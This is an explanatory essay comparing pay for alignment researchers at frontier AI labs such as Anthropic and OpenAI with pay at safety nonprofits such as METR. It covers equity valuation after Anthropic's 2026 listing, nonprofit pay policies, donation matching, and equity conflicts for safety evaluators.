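# The pay gap between AI labs and AI safety nonprofits: when to accept it and when to negotiate

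## How large the pay gap is

Frontier labs and safety nonprofits compete for people who can do alignment research, the technical work of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. Frontier labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable AI models and run safety teams alongside their other research and product teams. Safety nonprofits work mainly on reducing risks from advanced AI. Examples include METR, which tests whether new models could cause catastrophic harm, Redwood Research and FAR.AI, which also do research, and MATS, which trains new researchers. An engineer qualified to work for one kind of employer is often qualified to work for the other, but the pay is very different.

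The size of the gap depends on which parts of pay it includes. Base salary is fixed yearly cash pay, and a bonus is extra cash, usually for performance. Equity means shares in the employer, or rights to shares. Employers mostly grant it as restricted stock units, which are promises to hand over shares at a later date, or as stock options, which are rights to buy shares at a price fixed on the day of the grant (the exercise price). Employees come to own their equity gradually, often over four years, which is called vesting. Someone who leaves halfway through typically keeps about half. Total compensation is base salary, bonus and the yearly value of equity added together. It usually leaves out benefits such as health insurance, pension contributions and parental leave. A nonprofit has no shareholders, so it can in principle match a lab on everything except equity.

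### What the labs pay

California requires all but the smallest employers to include a salary range in each job advertisement. The rule does not cover equity or bonuses, which is one reason base salary is easier to compare.

In March 2026 Anthropic advertised *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* at $350,000 to $500,000, plus equity and benefits. It had advertised the same job in January at $315,000 to $340,000, and its 2024 range for *Research Engineer, Alignment Science* was $280,000 to $600,000. The minimum rose each time, while the maximum fell and then partly recovered. The job board Fast AI Jobs listed Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment* (2026) in June with the March range unchanged. Across the board's listings, the median of 89 disclosed research engineer salaries was $300,000.

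OpenAI's ranges overlap with these. In September 2026, OpenAI offered $380,000 to $500,000 plus equity for its *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations* role. In April, the range for its *Researcher, Misalignment Research* (2026) was $295,000 to $445,000, plus equity and, for eligible staff, performance bonuses. OpenAI gave the same figures for a researcher on pretraining safety. Software engineers on safety teams earn less. The base salary for OpenAI's *Fullstack Engineer, Safety Engineering* (2026) was $210,000 to $325,000. Outside safety, the range for OpenAI's *Research Engineer*, an applied AI role, was $250,000 to $555,000. Working on safety inside a lab doesn't seem to lower base salary much, though ranges this wide could hide a small difference.

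Total compensation is harder to estimate, because most of the evidence comes from Levels.fyi, a website where employees submit their own pay. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic salary data*, a stored copy of the site's figures from March 2026, lists $550,000 a year for a senior software engineer and $759,000 for a lead software engineer. Researchers probably earn more. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) gives ballpark estimates of around $1 million for a typical frontier lab researcher, based on Levels.fyi entries for two OpenAI grades, and more than $30 million for a handful of stars, based on news reports. The star figure is irrelevant to most people choosing between a lab and a nonprofit. The two Anthropic figures are a reasonable bracket for a mid-career engineer. Both are well above the middle of the posted salary ranges, and most of the difference is equity.

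### Why equity is hard to value

Anthropic's stock market listing shows the difficulty. Its shares had no public market until November 2026 (Anthropic, *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026), so employees had to rely on private valuations. Anthropic (2026) then priced its offering at $83 a share. The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed that day at $97.17 (Cameron, *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, 2026). A day later they were at $88.30, a fifth below the opening price (MarketWatch, *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO*, 2026).

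The listing was a windfall for people who already held equity. According to Cameron, Anthropic's employees held about 1.8 billion options with an average exercise price of $2.91. Someone with 10,000 options at that price could pay $29,100 for shares worth $830,000 at the offering price. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) counts both options and restricted stock units, and its total averages $43.9 million for each of roughly 5,300 employees. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth*, also puts the average above $40 million.

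That average is a poor guide for anyone weighing a job offer in December 2026. It is calculated before tax and the cost of exercising the options, and early hires raise it enormously. One outside estimate that Cameron cites has up to 2,800 employees holding more than $10 million and 600 holding more than $100 million. Even on those numbers, nearly half the staff hold less than a quarter of the average. More importantly, the gain came from the rise in the share price after the options were granted, and a new hire has missed that rise. An option granted today would normally have an exercise price near today's share price, so it pays nothing unless the shares rise further.

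A restricted stock unit keeps some value even if the shares fall, but it may end up worth more or less than the amount on the offer letter. Suppose a lab grants $1.2 million of stock over four years when the price is $88.30. That is about 13,590 shares, or 3,400 a year, worth $300,000 at the grant price. The yearly amount would rise to about $379,000 if the price returned to $111.50, and fall to $150,000 if the price dropped to half the grant price.

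Employees may also have to wait to sell their shares. Anthropic's staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading, according to Dina (2026), in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*. Much of the rest is covered by a lock-up, an agreement not to sell for a set time after a listing. MarketWatch lists further releases of employees' and investors' shares on 15 December, 5 January, 19 January and 2 February, then a larger one after the company's annual results and more over the following year. Existing employees therefore risk the price falling before they can sell. New hires will mostly escape the lock-up, since little of a new grant vests in the first months, but they will still have to wait for their shares to vest.

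OpenAI is still private. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has moved the window for a listing to 2027 (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*), and its president, Greg Brockman, said in November that the company expected to be ready in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). Until then, OpenAI employees can generally sell shares only when the company allows it, at a price that isn't set by an open market. Google DeepMind's parent, Alphabet, has traded publicly for two decades, so its vested shares are close to cash. The same $300,000 a year of equity is therefore worth rather different amounts to a cautious person, depending on which lab offers it.

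### What nonprofits pay

METR is the clearest example of a nonprofit that has tried to pay lab-level salaries. In 2024 it advertised $158,000 to $365,000 for research scientists and $180,000 to $420,000 for research engineers. Its 2025 posting for a *Senior Software Engineer* offered $257,795 to $340,943. In March 2026 the range for its *Member of Technical Staff, Research* was $250,000 to $450,000, and METR was open to paying "much higher" for very experienced and exceptional researchers. By June METR (2026) had raised the range for its general technical role to between $285,548 and $503,116, with the same allowance for exceptional people. In August it offered the same range for its *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*.

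METR's minimum salary for technical hires is now 81% higher than the bottom of its 2024 research scientist range, while the maximum is 38% higher than the top. METR was already offering some high salaries in 2024, when it advertised one senior role at up to $555,000.

METR now offers its highest pay to security specialists. *METR DFIR Role* (Ottenheimer, 2026), a blog post hostile to METR, quotes a range of $402,048 to $578,583 for a cyberforensics job. In November, METR's open jobs ranged from $153,000–$215,000 for an IT systems engineer to $492,000–$578,000 for a chief information security officer, according to *METR — Unlimited PTO Jobs* on the job site 4 Day Week. High pay at METR therefore depends on having particular skills, and someone in a support role there may earn less than half of what a researcher does.

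METR promises "base salaries competitive with top AI labs" on its *Careers* page, and job postings support this claim. The midpoint of METR's general technical range is about $394,000, compared with $425,000 for Anthropic's alignment role and $370,000 for OpenAI's misalignment role. Midpoints may differ from average offers, and two employers may place the same person at different points in their ranges. METR also matches pension contributions in full up to 8% of salary, which is up to $24,000 a year on a $300,000 salary.

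But METR is not typical. The most systematic evidence on nonprofits more broadly comes from tax filings, though it is now dated. A US nonprofit must file a public return each year, Form 990, which lists the pay of its officers, directors, trustees and key employees, and of its highest-paid other employees if they earn more than $100,000. While MATS was reviewing its own salaries, Ryan Kidd of MATS gathered these disclosures for 2019 to 2023 from many organisations in AI safety and in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. The most common pay in 2023 was about $178,000.

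Many people who earned less than $100,000 are missing from those data. Kidd thought that this mattered little for the medians, because pay seemed to follow a lognormal distribution, with a long tail of high earners and a single peak well above the cut-off. That is reasonable, but the form also lists only the five highest-paid staff besides leaders and key employees, so at a nonprofit of forty people most of the researchers never appear, whatever they earn. The $178,000 therefore probably overstates what an ordinary researcher was making in 2023. But pay has risen since then, and METR's 2026 minimum for technical staff is 60% above that figure. The sample also mixes research groups with other bodies, including the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, and leaves out OpenAI's nonprofit arm.

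Kidd also found that organisations of similar size, such as Redwood Research and FAR.AI, paid quite differently for equivalent roles. Kidd thought the most likely cause was unequal funding, and that inconsistent pay policies might also have contributed. These differences may matter more to a candidate than the $178,000. Because there is no single nonprofit rate, an employer's latest job posting and Form 990 are better guides than any figure for the whole field.

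### Three offers for one engineer

A mid-career research engineer in the San Francisco area might have three offers. The lab offers a base salary of $425,000, the middle of Anthropic's range for alignment work. The high-paying nonprofit offers $394,000, the middle of METR's range. The typical nonprofit offers $178,000, the most common figure in the 2023 filings. The lab's total compensation is assumed to be either $550,000 or $1 million, the two ends of the bracket above, with everything beyond base salary in equity. The market rate here is the engineer's best offer, the lab's, and the pay discount is the share of that offer the engineer would give up by joining a nonprofit.

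| | High-paying nonprofit | Typical nonprofit |
|---|---|---|
| Base salary | $394,000 | $178,000 |
| Gap to the lab, base salary only | $31,000 (7%) | $247,000 (58%) |
| Gap if the lab's total is $550,000 | $156,000 (28%) | $372,000 (68%) |
| Gap if the lab's total is $1 million | $606,000 (61%) | $822,000 (82%) |

At the high-paying nonprofit, equity accounts for 80% of the gap in the cautious case and 95% in the generous one. A good pension match could cover most of the remaining $31,000, unless the lab has one as well. Nobody knows what the lab's shares will be worth, and if they did badly, the engineer's financial sacrifice could shrink to very little.

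At the typical nonprofit, equity makes up about a third of the pay gap in the cautious case and 70% in the generous one. The rest is a cash difference of $247,000 a year, which would remain even if the lab's shares became worthless. In base salary alone, the engineer gives up more than half of what the lab pays.

The $178,000 is the least reliable number in the example because it is three years old and covers many kinds of roles, not only engineering. If typical nonprofits have since raised pay by a quarter, to about $222,000, the gap in base salary would still be just over $200,000, nearly half of what the lab pays in cash.

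## How nonprofits set pay, and whether they should match the market

The midpoint of METR's technical range is $216,000 above the most common nonprofit pay in the 2023 filings. Funding and the three years between the figures explain part of that difference, but nonprofits also disagree about what a salary should depend on. METR looks at what similar jobs pay at the labs. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion site LessWrong and a conference venue in Berkeley, looks at what the person could earn elsewhere. AIM, a charity incubator that works outside AI safety, looks at what the person needs.

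### Three pay rules

METR sets pay by comparing jobs, and it aims to match the labs on base salary but not on equity. Its budget therefore depends on what Anthropic and OpenAI decide to pay. METR had 35 staff in August 2026, so every $10,000 added to average pay costs it $350,000 a year, before payroll taxes and pension contributions.

Lightcone sets a person's salary at 70% of a conservative estimate of what they could earn in a fairly similar industry job. An engineer who could earn $450,000 would get $315,000. A past salary or a firm job offer can settle the estimate, and otherwise Lightcone has asked independent evaluators with industry experience. Lightcone announced the discount in 2021 and was still applying it at the end of 2024, when its core staff earned about $190,000 on average, with a median of about $160,000. Its chief technology officer, who had previously made more than $400,000,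 earned about $300,000.

Setting a salary at 70% of market pay requires an estimate of market pay, which is hard to make. In 2021 Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, agreed that the comparison was roughly with the highest offer a person could get, excluding extreme cases such as founding a hugely successful company. A conservative estimate of pay for a similar job can be far lower. For an engineer whose lab offer is $425,000 in base salary and $1 million in total, 70% is either $297,500 or $700,000, depending on whether equity counts.

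One defender of below-market pay compared it to hiring a neighbour who is a landscaper to plant a hedge between your two gardens. The landscaper will enjoy the hedge too, so it seems fair to pay less than the usual hourly rate. A critic replied that if the hedge benefits many other people, they should all chip in to pay the landscaper in full, and the landscaper can then contribute like everyone else. The reply fits AI safety better, since researchers get only a tiny share of the benefit of their work. Any good case for below-market pay has to rest on what nonprofits can do with the money they save.

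AIM ignores market rates, seniority, experience and performance when it sets pay. Under its 2026 policy, staff work out a budget on a private template, then request a single figure and explain the main circumstances behind it. AIM accepts requests that fit the policy and that it can responsibly afford, and it doesn't negotiate or question anyone's lifestyle. The full-time range in London is £40,000 to £90,000. Elsewhere the range moves by half the difference in living costs, so in a city 20% more expensive than London it would be £44,000 to £99,000.

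Under AIM's needs-based pay policy, salary requests stayed well below the ceiling, although outsiders had warned that everyone would ask for the maximum. The average salary rose by about £10,000; nearly everyone had previously earned between £42,000 and £55,000. In an April 2026 staff survey, 94% supported needs-based pay, but this was a small group, and an unusual one because people who wanted or needed more money had mostly worked elsewhere. For the same reason, AIM expects future hires to use more of the salary range. A US nonprofit that wanted to copy the policy would need legal advice, since paying people according to their family circumstances may break discrimination law.

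### Arguments for paying the market rate

The most obvious benefit of higher pay is a larger pool of applicants. *Considerations on Compensation* (2021), an essay by a software engineer who donated to AI safety work, argues that money probably wouldn't persuade anyone who already knows about the cause and rejects it. It suggests that better prospects are people who are earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the income. Some of them would switch to direct work if they could still afford a house and children in the Bay Area. The essay also predicts interest from engineers who have never heard of the organisation and would notice it because it paid like a large technology company.

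Speed is another reason to pay more than the minimum. The essay favours having too many good applicants and spending time choosing among them, rather than trying to find the lowest salary each candidate would accept. This makes most sense for an organisation that expects dangerous AI systems soon. Leaving a research post empty for six months to save $50,000 a year is a bad bargain if the research is urgent.

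Low pay also excludes people who have no other money. AIM found that 47% of its staff relied financially on a partner, family or friends, and that 88% were saving less than they wanted for the long term. At least three times in 18 months, it lost its preferred candidate over a gap of about £5,000 a year. In the April survey, 35% of staff said they were at least somewhat likely to look for another job within a year if their pay stayed the same. But AIM's salaries were far below those at AI safety nonprofits, so its experience strongly supports paying enough to live on, including for people with children or debts, but only weakly supports raising a $300,000 salary to $400,000.

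Whether a higher salary is worth the money depends on how much better a hire it attracts. In 2017 and 2018, the careers charity 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism asked a few dozen leaders of effective altruism organisations how much money would make up for a typical recent hire being unable to work for three years. The leaders commonly gave figures in the hundreds of thousands of dollars for junior hires and millions for senior ones, far more than their salaries.

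Those answers probably overstate what an employer should pay. The leaders surveyed didn't have to pay the sums they named, and the salaries they offered were nowhere near as large. They were also thinking of people they had already chosen and trained. In the 2018 version, the hire would stop working for anyone, so the answers included good work that the person might otherwise have done at another organisation. A pay decision depends on a much smaller amount, the difference in value between the person a higher salary attracts and the person who would otherwise take the job. If the first would do work worth $1 million over three years and the second $800,000, the better hire justifies at most about $67,000 a year in extra pay.

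### What it costs

Raising pay to attract new people usually means raising it for existing staff too. Suppose a nonprofit has 20 researchers on $200,000, and raising salaries by 10% would let it hire four more. Its salary bill would go from $4 million to $5.28 million. Each new researcher would earn $220,000 but add $320,000 to the bill, because the other 20 would get a raise too. The nonprofit could pay only the newcomers more, but existing staff tend to find out.

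If the budget is fixed, paying more means hiring fewer people. $4 million pays for either 20 people at $200,000 or ten at about $400,000, the middle of METR's range. The ten would have to be twice as productive, on average, to produce as much as the 20. That is possible in research, where a few people often produce much of the best work, but an employer would need to be good at identifying them before hiring them.

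High salaries may also put off donors. *Considerations on Compensation* argues that this risk is small, because a headline about a charity paying engineers $500,000 would look little worse than one about $300,000. It expects most funders of work on the long-term future to accept market pay, but concedes that donors new to the cause might not. METR has already had some bad publicity of this kind. Ottenheimer opens with a joke about the salary for METR's cyberforensics job, then points out that METR had just disclosed the theft of an access key, which cost it about $600,000 in computing credits. But most of Ottenheimer's criticism concerns METR's independence from OpenAI, which lower salaries wouldn't change.

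### Whether high pay attracts less committed people

In 2022 James Ozden argued that rising salaries at effective altruism organisations would draw in people who cared less about doing good. Ozden pointed out that nearly everyone in a small organisation makes decisions that affect its direction. A less committed researcher might choose questions because they are interesting rather than useful, and a less committed operations manager might hire others who are also less committed. Ozden had seen two people with different priorities badly disrupt the work of a group of ten. Ozden was worried about salaries above roughly $150,000, or 120% of the market rate for similar jobs, and didn't want organisations to pay badly. One of Ozden's suggestions was to pay up to 80% of the market rate, with the percentage falling as salaries rose, so that someone who could earn $200,000 elsewhere might get $120,000.

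Stefan Schubert replied that accepting low pay is a weak sign of the kind of commitment Ozden had in mind. Many people from the wider charity world would work for a modest salary without caring much about which projects do the most good, while some very careful and committed people would refuse. Schubert cited research led by the psychologist Lucius Caviola, which measured two traits in the general population: expansive altruism, a willingness to give up resources for others, including distant strangers, and effectiveness-focus, a willingness to choose the most effective way of helping. The two were only weakly correlated, so accepting a pay cut might be evidence of the first trait but little evidence of the second. Ozden largely accepted this point.

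David Moss doubted that the data could support it. The correlation was about 0.24, which is fairly large by the standards of personality psychology. More seriously, the researchers had built both scales partly from the questions that best predicted interest in effective altruism. That makes the scales useful for prediction but unreliable as measures of two separate traits, and the true correlation could be higher or lower. An alternative measure of altruism correlated at 0.39 with effectiveness-focus.

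Even a correlation of 0.39 would leave about 85% of the variation in one trait unexplained by the other. Moss's criticism makes Schubert's evidence less certain, but it doesn't make a pay cut a good test of judgement. Willingness to take a pay cut is harder to fake than an interview answer, but taking one is much easier for someone with savings or a well-paid partner. AIM used low pay as a filter for years and came to think that it partly selected for people who could afford to work there.

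### Evidence from field experiments

Three experiments with real jobs tested whether better rewards attract worse-motivated applicants. Ernesto Dal Bó, Frederico Finan and Martín Rossi (2013) studied how the Mexican government recruited community development workers. Advertisements at 106 recruitment sites offered either 3,750 or 5,000 pesos a month, chosen at random. The higher salary attracted applicants who did better on an intelligence test and at least as well on a questionnaire about motivation for public service. It also made selected candidates about 15 percentage points more likely to take the job. Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi estimated that a 1% rise in pay brings in about 2% more workers, the same ratio as in the example of the 20 researchers.

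Erika Deserranno (2019) found the opposite effect on motivation in Uganda. The charity BRAC was recruiting health promoters in villages where the job was new and earnings would vary from person to person. Advertisements in different villages mentioned the low end, the middle or the high end of expected earnings, while actual pay was the same everywhere. Higher figures attracted more applicants and made the posts easier to fill. But they also made people think the job did less for the community, and they discouraged people who gave more to a health charity in an experimental game. The more generous recruits stayed longer and performed better.

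Nava Ashraf, Oriana Bandiera, Edward Davenport and Scott Lee (2020) got a more complicated result in Zambia, where the government's recruitment posters for health workers stressed career prospects in some districts and service to the community in others. The career posters attracted less altruistic applicants on average, but only because the less talented applicants were less altruistic. Highly skilled people have good alternatives, so those who apply for a modest public job tend to care about it. The government hired from the top of the pool, and the workers recruited with career posters visited more households than those recruited with service posters. Child malnutrition in their areas fell by 25%.

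The Zambian mechanism probably applies best to alignment research. METR's applicants have excellent alternatives, and even at METR's salaries the engineer in the last section would earn at least $156,000 a year less than at the lab. Someone who applies anyway is unlikely to be motivated mainly by money. METR also tests ability directly, with coding tasks, take-home work and often a two-day trial, so it can pick from the top of the pool as the Zambian government did. The Ugandan result is more worrying for a new nonprofit that few applicants have heard of, because a high salary may be one of the few things they know about it.

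All three results are weaker evidence about researchers. The jobs paid a tiny fraction of a researcher's salary, and an extra $100,000 may affect someone earning $300,000 quite differently from how an extra 1,250 pesos affects someone earning 3,750. The Zambian posters didn't vary pay. Supervisors can also count household visits, but they might not notice for years that a researcher is choosing comfortable problems, so mistakes about motivation do more harm in research. The experiments give a nonprofit little reason to use low pay as a filter, provided it can judge candidates well by other means.

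### Why METR is still short of people

High pay has not been enough for METR to hire all the people it wants. Beth Barnes, who left OpenAI in 2022 and founded METR, told Business Insider in August 2026 that the organisation could raise the money it needed but was short of people. Barnes wanted a team several times larger. METR was then offering up to $503,000, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese account of the interview.

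Pay still matters, and Barnes's statement shows that a large cash salary isn't enough by itself. METR couldn't match the labs' equity, and in August many Anthropic employees were still waiting for the listing that would make them rich. Chris Painter, METR's president, thought clear regulation might persuade more lab employees to join even without equity, which suggests that they also care about whether the work will have any effect.

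Part of the problem is that few people have the skills. *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) describes the same shortage among organisations that might audit AI companies. A bill in Massachusetts would require yearly audits of safety practices and independent assessments of catastrophic risk about every four months, so demand could grow quickly. In the short run, a nonprofit that raises its pay mostly hires people away from other employers. This increases the total amount of safety research if they come from a lab's product team, but may hardly change it if they come from Redwood Research or FAR.AI. Over several years, better pay could also encourage more people to train for the work.

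METR has good reason to match the labs' base salaries because it has the money, struggles to find people, and tests applicants thoroughly. A nonprofit that turns away good applicants for lack of funds has less reason to do so. It would do better to pay enough that no suitable applicant turns down the job because they couldn't live on the salary, and spend the rest on hiring more people.

### Where the money for salaries will come from

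Many nonprofits may soon have more to spend, largely because of the AI companies. Alexander Berger runs Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy. He expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic has now listed, but OpenAI hasn't. Coefficient Giving's grants for technical AI safety had already grown from $40 million in 2024 to more than $140 million in 2025. One of its grants, worth $36 million, supports Redwood Research.

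The new money is uncertain in both amount and timing. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic's charitable fund, its employees' pledges and the company's matching gifts were together worth about $156 billion on the day of the listing. Four days later, the fall in the share price had cut that to $144 billion. The founders have separately pledged 80% of their shares, but those pledges aren't legally binding. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) notes that the lock-up will delay many employees' larger gifts until spring 2027. Much of what they give may go to global health or animal welfare.

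METR relies on donations, but it can't take most of this money directly. To protect its independence, it refuses funding from frontier AI companies and their employees, though it accepts computing credits from the companies. It may still benefit if Anthropic employees' support for Redwood or MATS leads other donors to move their money to METR.

It is risky to raise salaries with a one-time gift, because staff will expect the same pay every year. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, so did a fund that had made large grants for AI safety, and some people who had left their jobs to start new projects lost their funding within months. A nonprofit that receives one large gift can spend it on signing or retention bonuses, which it doesn't have to repeat, and raise base salaries only as far as its regular donors can support.

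## When taking the lower-paid job makes sense

Even a nonprofit that pays as much as it can will usually pay less than a lab, so a candidate with both offers has to decide whether the difference is worth giving up. That depends on how much good they would do in each job, how much of the lab's pay they would donate, how each job would affect their later career, and how much they would miss the money.

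Only the difference between a worker and the next-best candidate counts, as in the employer's decision about pay. This idea is called replaceability. Suppose an engineer at a nonprofit would do research worth $900,000 a year, meaning donors would have to spend that much to get the same benefit elsewhere. If the runner-up would do research worth $600,000 for the same salary, the engineer adds $300,000. On a lab's safety team, the engineer's work might be worth $1 million a year and the runner-up's $850,000, so the engineer would add $150,000. The engineer therefore does $150,000 a year more good at the nonprofit, even though the lab work is worth more in total.

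Nobody can estimate such figures precisely. 80,000 Hours thinks replaceability is usually too hard to model to be given much weight, and it treats a job offer as some evidence that the person would do better than the runner-up. The calculation is simpler when a post would otherwise stay empty, as some at METR probably would. The engineer then adds the full $900,000, minus the salary, which the nonprofit could have spent on something else. A lab salary doesn't need to be subtracted in the same way, because the lab's investors and customers wouldn't otherwise have given the money to charity.

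### What the extra pay could fund

The engineer from the first section has a lab offer of $550,000 ($425,000 in base salary and $125,000 in shares) and an offer of $178,000 from a typical nonprofit. The gap is $372,000 before tax. If federal income tax takes 33% of that, California income tax 10% and payroll taxes 3%, the gap after tax is about $200,000 a year.

The engineer might give 10% or 50% of that $200,000 to AI safety charities. A donation match, which is an employer's promise to add to what an employee gives, could increase the total. Anthropic offers new staff a 1:1 match on up to 25% of their equity grant, according to its careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*. Early employees get a 3:1 match on up to half their equity, according to one of them in the comments on Carlsmith's *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025). In this example, the cap is $31,250 a year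 for new staff and $62,500 for early staff.

| Share of the extra $200,000 given | No match | 1:1 match, no cap | Anthropic, new staff | Anthropic, early staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $20,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 | $80,000 |
| 50% | $100,000 | $200,000 | $131,250 | $287,500 |

These are the yearly donations that charities would lose if the engineer chose the nonprofit. Someone who would give 10% does more good at the nonprofit in every case, because the $150,000 advantage in direct work is larger than any figure in that row. Someone who would give 50% should still choose the nonprofit if there is no match or if Anthropic's terms for new staff apply, though the margin is narrow on those terms. With an uncapped match or the early terms, that person would do more good at the lab. Without a match, the lab job does more good only if the engineer gives away more than 75% of the extra income.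 On the terms for new staff, the threshold is about 59%.

The answer depends on the size of the gap. If the lab's offer were really worth $1 million, the engineer would have over $400,000 a year extra after tax, and giving away half of it would exceed the $150,000 even without a match. The after-tax gap between a $550,000 lab offer and METR's pay is only about $80,000. Giving half of that under the new-staff match would direct about $71,000 a year to charity, so METR's work would need only a modest advantage to justify the lower pay.

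Tax relief on donations, which the table leaves out, favours the lab job. Gifts to charity reduce income tax, so someone who gives up $100,000 of spending could donate up to about $175,000. Political donations get no tax relief, and Anthropic's match covers only charities. One Anthropic employee who had pledged half their equity to charity wondered whether that had been a mistake, because political giving might do more good.

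### How much lab employees give

These sums matter only if the person would actually donate. About half of Anthropic's staff take part in its matching programme, and Canelakes cites an estimate that they have pledged about $23 billion in shares, which the company would match with roughly $53 billion. That is $2.30 for every dollar pledged, so about two-thirds of the pledged value must qualify for the 3:1 match. A new hire can't expect to have nearly the same effect. The pledges are less than a tenth of the employee equity pool described in the first section, even though some individuals have pledged half of what they own.

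The matching money adds to total charitable giving. Pollard says Anthropic pays it in a separate class of shares, and *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* (Weinberg) describes what the company's giving costs its investors. Few of those investors would have given the same amount to AI safety themselves.

Pledges can take a long time to reach a working charity. Many donors use a donor-advised fund, an account that holds donated money until the donor chooses where to send it. The law sets no minimum yearly payout for these funds. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* (2026) quotes David Callahan, who edits a publication on philanthropy, as saying that very rich people tend to give modestly at first, partly because they are busy. Callahan still expected Anthropic's donors to follow through eventually.

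In 2025 a critic complained that nobody seemed to have done anything interesting with an earlier chance to sell Anthropic shares. An employee replied that many colleagues had used the proceeds to exercise more options so they could give more later, and that some large gifts were in preparation. The shares then rose enormously, so waiting made financial sense, but the critic worried that the money would be no use if it arrived after dangerous AI systems did. A researcher who joins a nonprofit can start work right away, while a new lab employee who plans to donate has to wait for shares that vest over several years.

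Lab employees also can't donate to every nonprofit. METR turns down their money, so an engineer who thinks METR is the most useful organisation in the field probably can't support it by joining Anthropic and donating, but could by working at METR.

### Equity and safety judgements

Joe Carlsmith's move to Anthropic is the best-documented case of someone deciding to accept lab equity despite misgivings. Carlsmith, a philosopher, spent nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy, where he led a team studying the risks of advanced AI. He left in November 2025 to help design the document that sets out how Anthropic's Claude models should behave. He didn't give money as a reason for moving. He thought working there might be the best way he could help, though he also put the chance that advanced AI destroys humanity's future at 10% or more.

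Adam Scholl asked why Carlsmith felt comfortable taking equity. Scholl argued that someone who may have to judge whether a model is safe shouldn't stand to lose a lot of money by concluding that it isn't. Scholl had argued more generally in *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity* that nearly everyone at an AI company whose job is to warn about risks would lose money if the company listened and stopped releasing models.

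If a safety finding delayed a product and took 10% off the share price, a recent hire with a $1.2 million share grant would lose $120,000, and an early employee with $10 million in shares would lose $1 million. Pledging the shares to charity would shift the loss from the employee to their favourite charities, which would also lose any matching donations on that money.

Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real, and said it applied even more to the company's leaders. But he wouldn't turn the money down casually. He wanted to be able to donate, pay for his own projects, change career, help his family and perhaps raise children. He openly said that some of these reasons were not altruistic. He planned to accept the equity for now, keep his spending low enough that he could cope financially if he left or the shares fell, and give the equity up later if his role or the wider situation called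 for it.

The last part of that plan is its weak point. Carlsmith would be most likely to need to give up the equity after gaining more influence, when he would probably have more of it to lose. It would be safer to set a condition in advance, such as refusing further shares if he joins any team that approves releases, than to rely on his future judgement.

Another Anthropic employee thought their own equity barely affected their decisions. They argued that their friends and colleagues influenced their views far more, and that they already wanted Anthropic to succeed because colleagues with similar values would donate vastly larger sums. A commenter rightly objected that people don't notice everything that influences them, and the employee conceded that outsiders had no reason to take their word for it. But if the employee is right about social pressure, refusing equity would leave most of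 the bias in place, and only working somewhere else would remove it.

Labs could reduce the problem by paying safety staff the same total in cash instead of shares. Carlsmith warned against paying them less, because strong researchers who care about both safety and money would then choose other teams. A candidate who can't get cash can at least sell shares as they vest, though the value of unvested shares would still depend on the company's success.

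A nonprofit salary avoids this conflict, and that matters most in jobs that involve judging a lab's models. The benefit is smaller for an engineer who builds research tools, because few of their decisions would move a share price. But a nonprofit that depends on donations from Anthropic employees still has a reason to hope that Anthropic's shares do well.

### Disagreement about lab work

Views about whether lab work helps can change the answer more than a donation match does. In the worked example, the lab job did $150,000 a year of good. If the engineer came to believe that it instead did $100,000 of harm by speeding up the development of dangerous systems, the nonprofit's advantage would grow from $150,000 to $400,000, which is more than any figure in the table.

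80,000 Hours says that whether to work at an AI lab depends on the role, the company and the person. It considers some safety, security and governance jobs at labs among the most valuable anywhere, but recommends avoiding most other lab jobs because they mainly make the company more successful and speed up AI progress. It also rejects the excuse that someone else would do the harmful work anyway. A high salary is therefore a poor reason to take a lab job outside safety, unless the person thinks the company is good for the world overall.

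Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, went further in October 2026 and urged safety-minded staff to leave the frontier labs. Anyone who agrees with him should be willing to accept a much larger pay cut. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute, thinks a unique post in government or at a nonprofit can matter more than one at a lab. This fits the replaceability argument, because a small institute with an unusual job to fill may not find anyone, while a lab can usually find another strong engineer.

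Some researchers have moved from labs to nonprofits. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) explains Joe Benton's decision to leave in late August and join METR. Benton doubts that governments will restrain AI companies while nobody outside can see what they are building, and wants to show that independent checks are possible. Josh Engels also moved to METR in 2026. These moves show that some researchers value independent work highly, but not how much pay they would give up for it, because Benton doesn't mention pay, METR's base salaries are close to the labs', and people who leave a lab normally keep their vested shares.

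Someone already at a lab should compare the nonprofit's pay with the salary and shares they would receive from now on, leaving out what they already own. If they have several million dollars in vested shares, they can also afford a pay cut that would be painful for a new graduate.

### Later career options

*Considerations on Compensation* warns that a software engineer who joins a small charity may find it harder to return to industry, and that the resulting loss of earnings could easily exceed the pay cut itself. In the worked example, two years at the typical nonprofit would cost the engineer $744,000 in pay before tax. To lose as much again after returning to industry, they would have to earn about 14% less than $550,000 a year for ten years.

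The risk is probably smaller in alignment research. The same essay makes an exception for organisations that do large-scale machine learning, because their work resembles that of technology companies. Anthropic hired Carlsmith after he had spent years at a grantmaker, and the company says about half its technical staff had no previous machine learning experience. An engineer who spends two years testing frontier models at METR should be at least as attractive to a lab as these hires, though one who spends two years maintaining a charity's website may not be.

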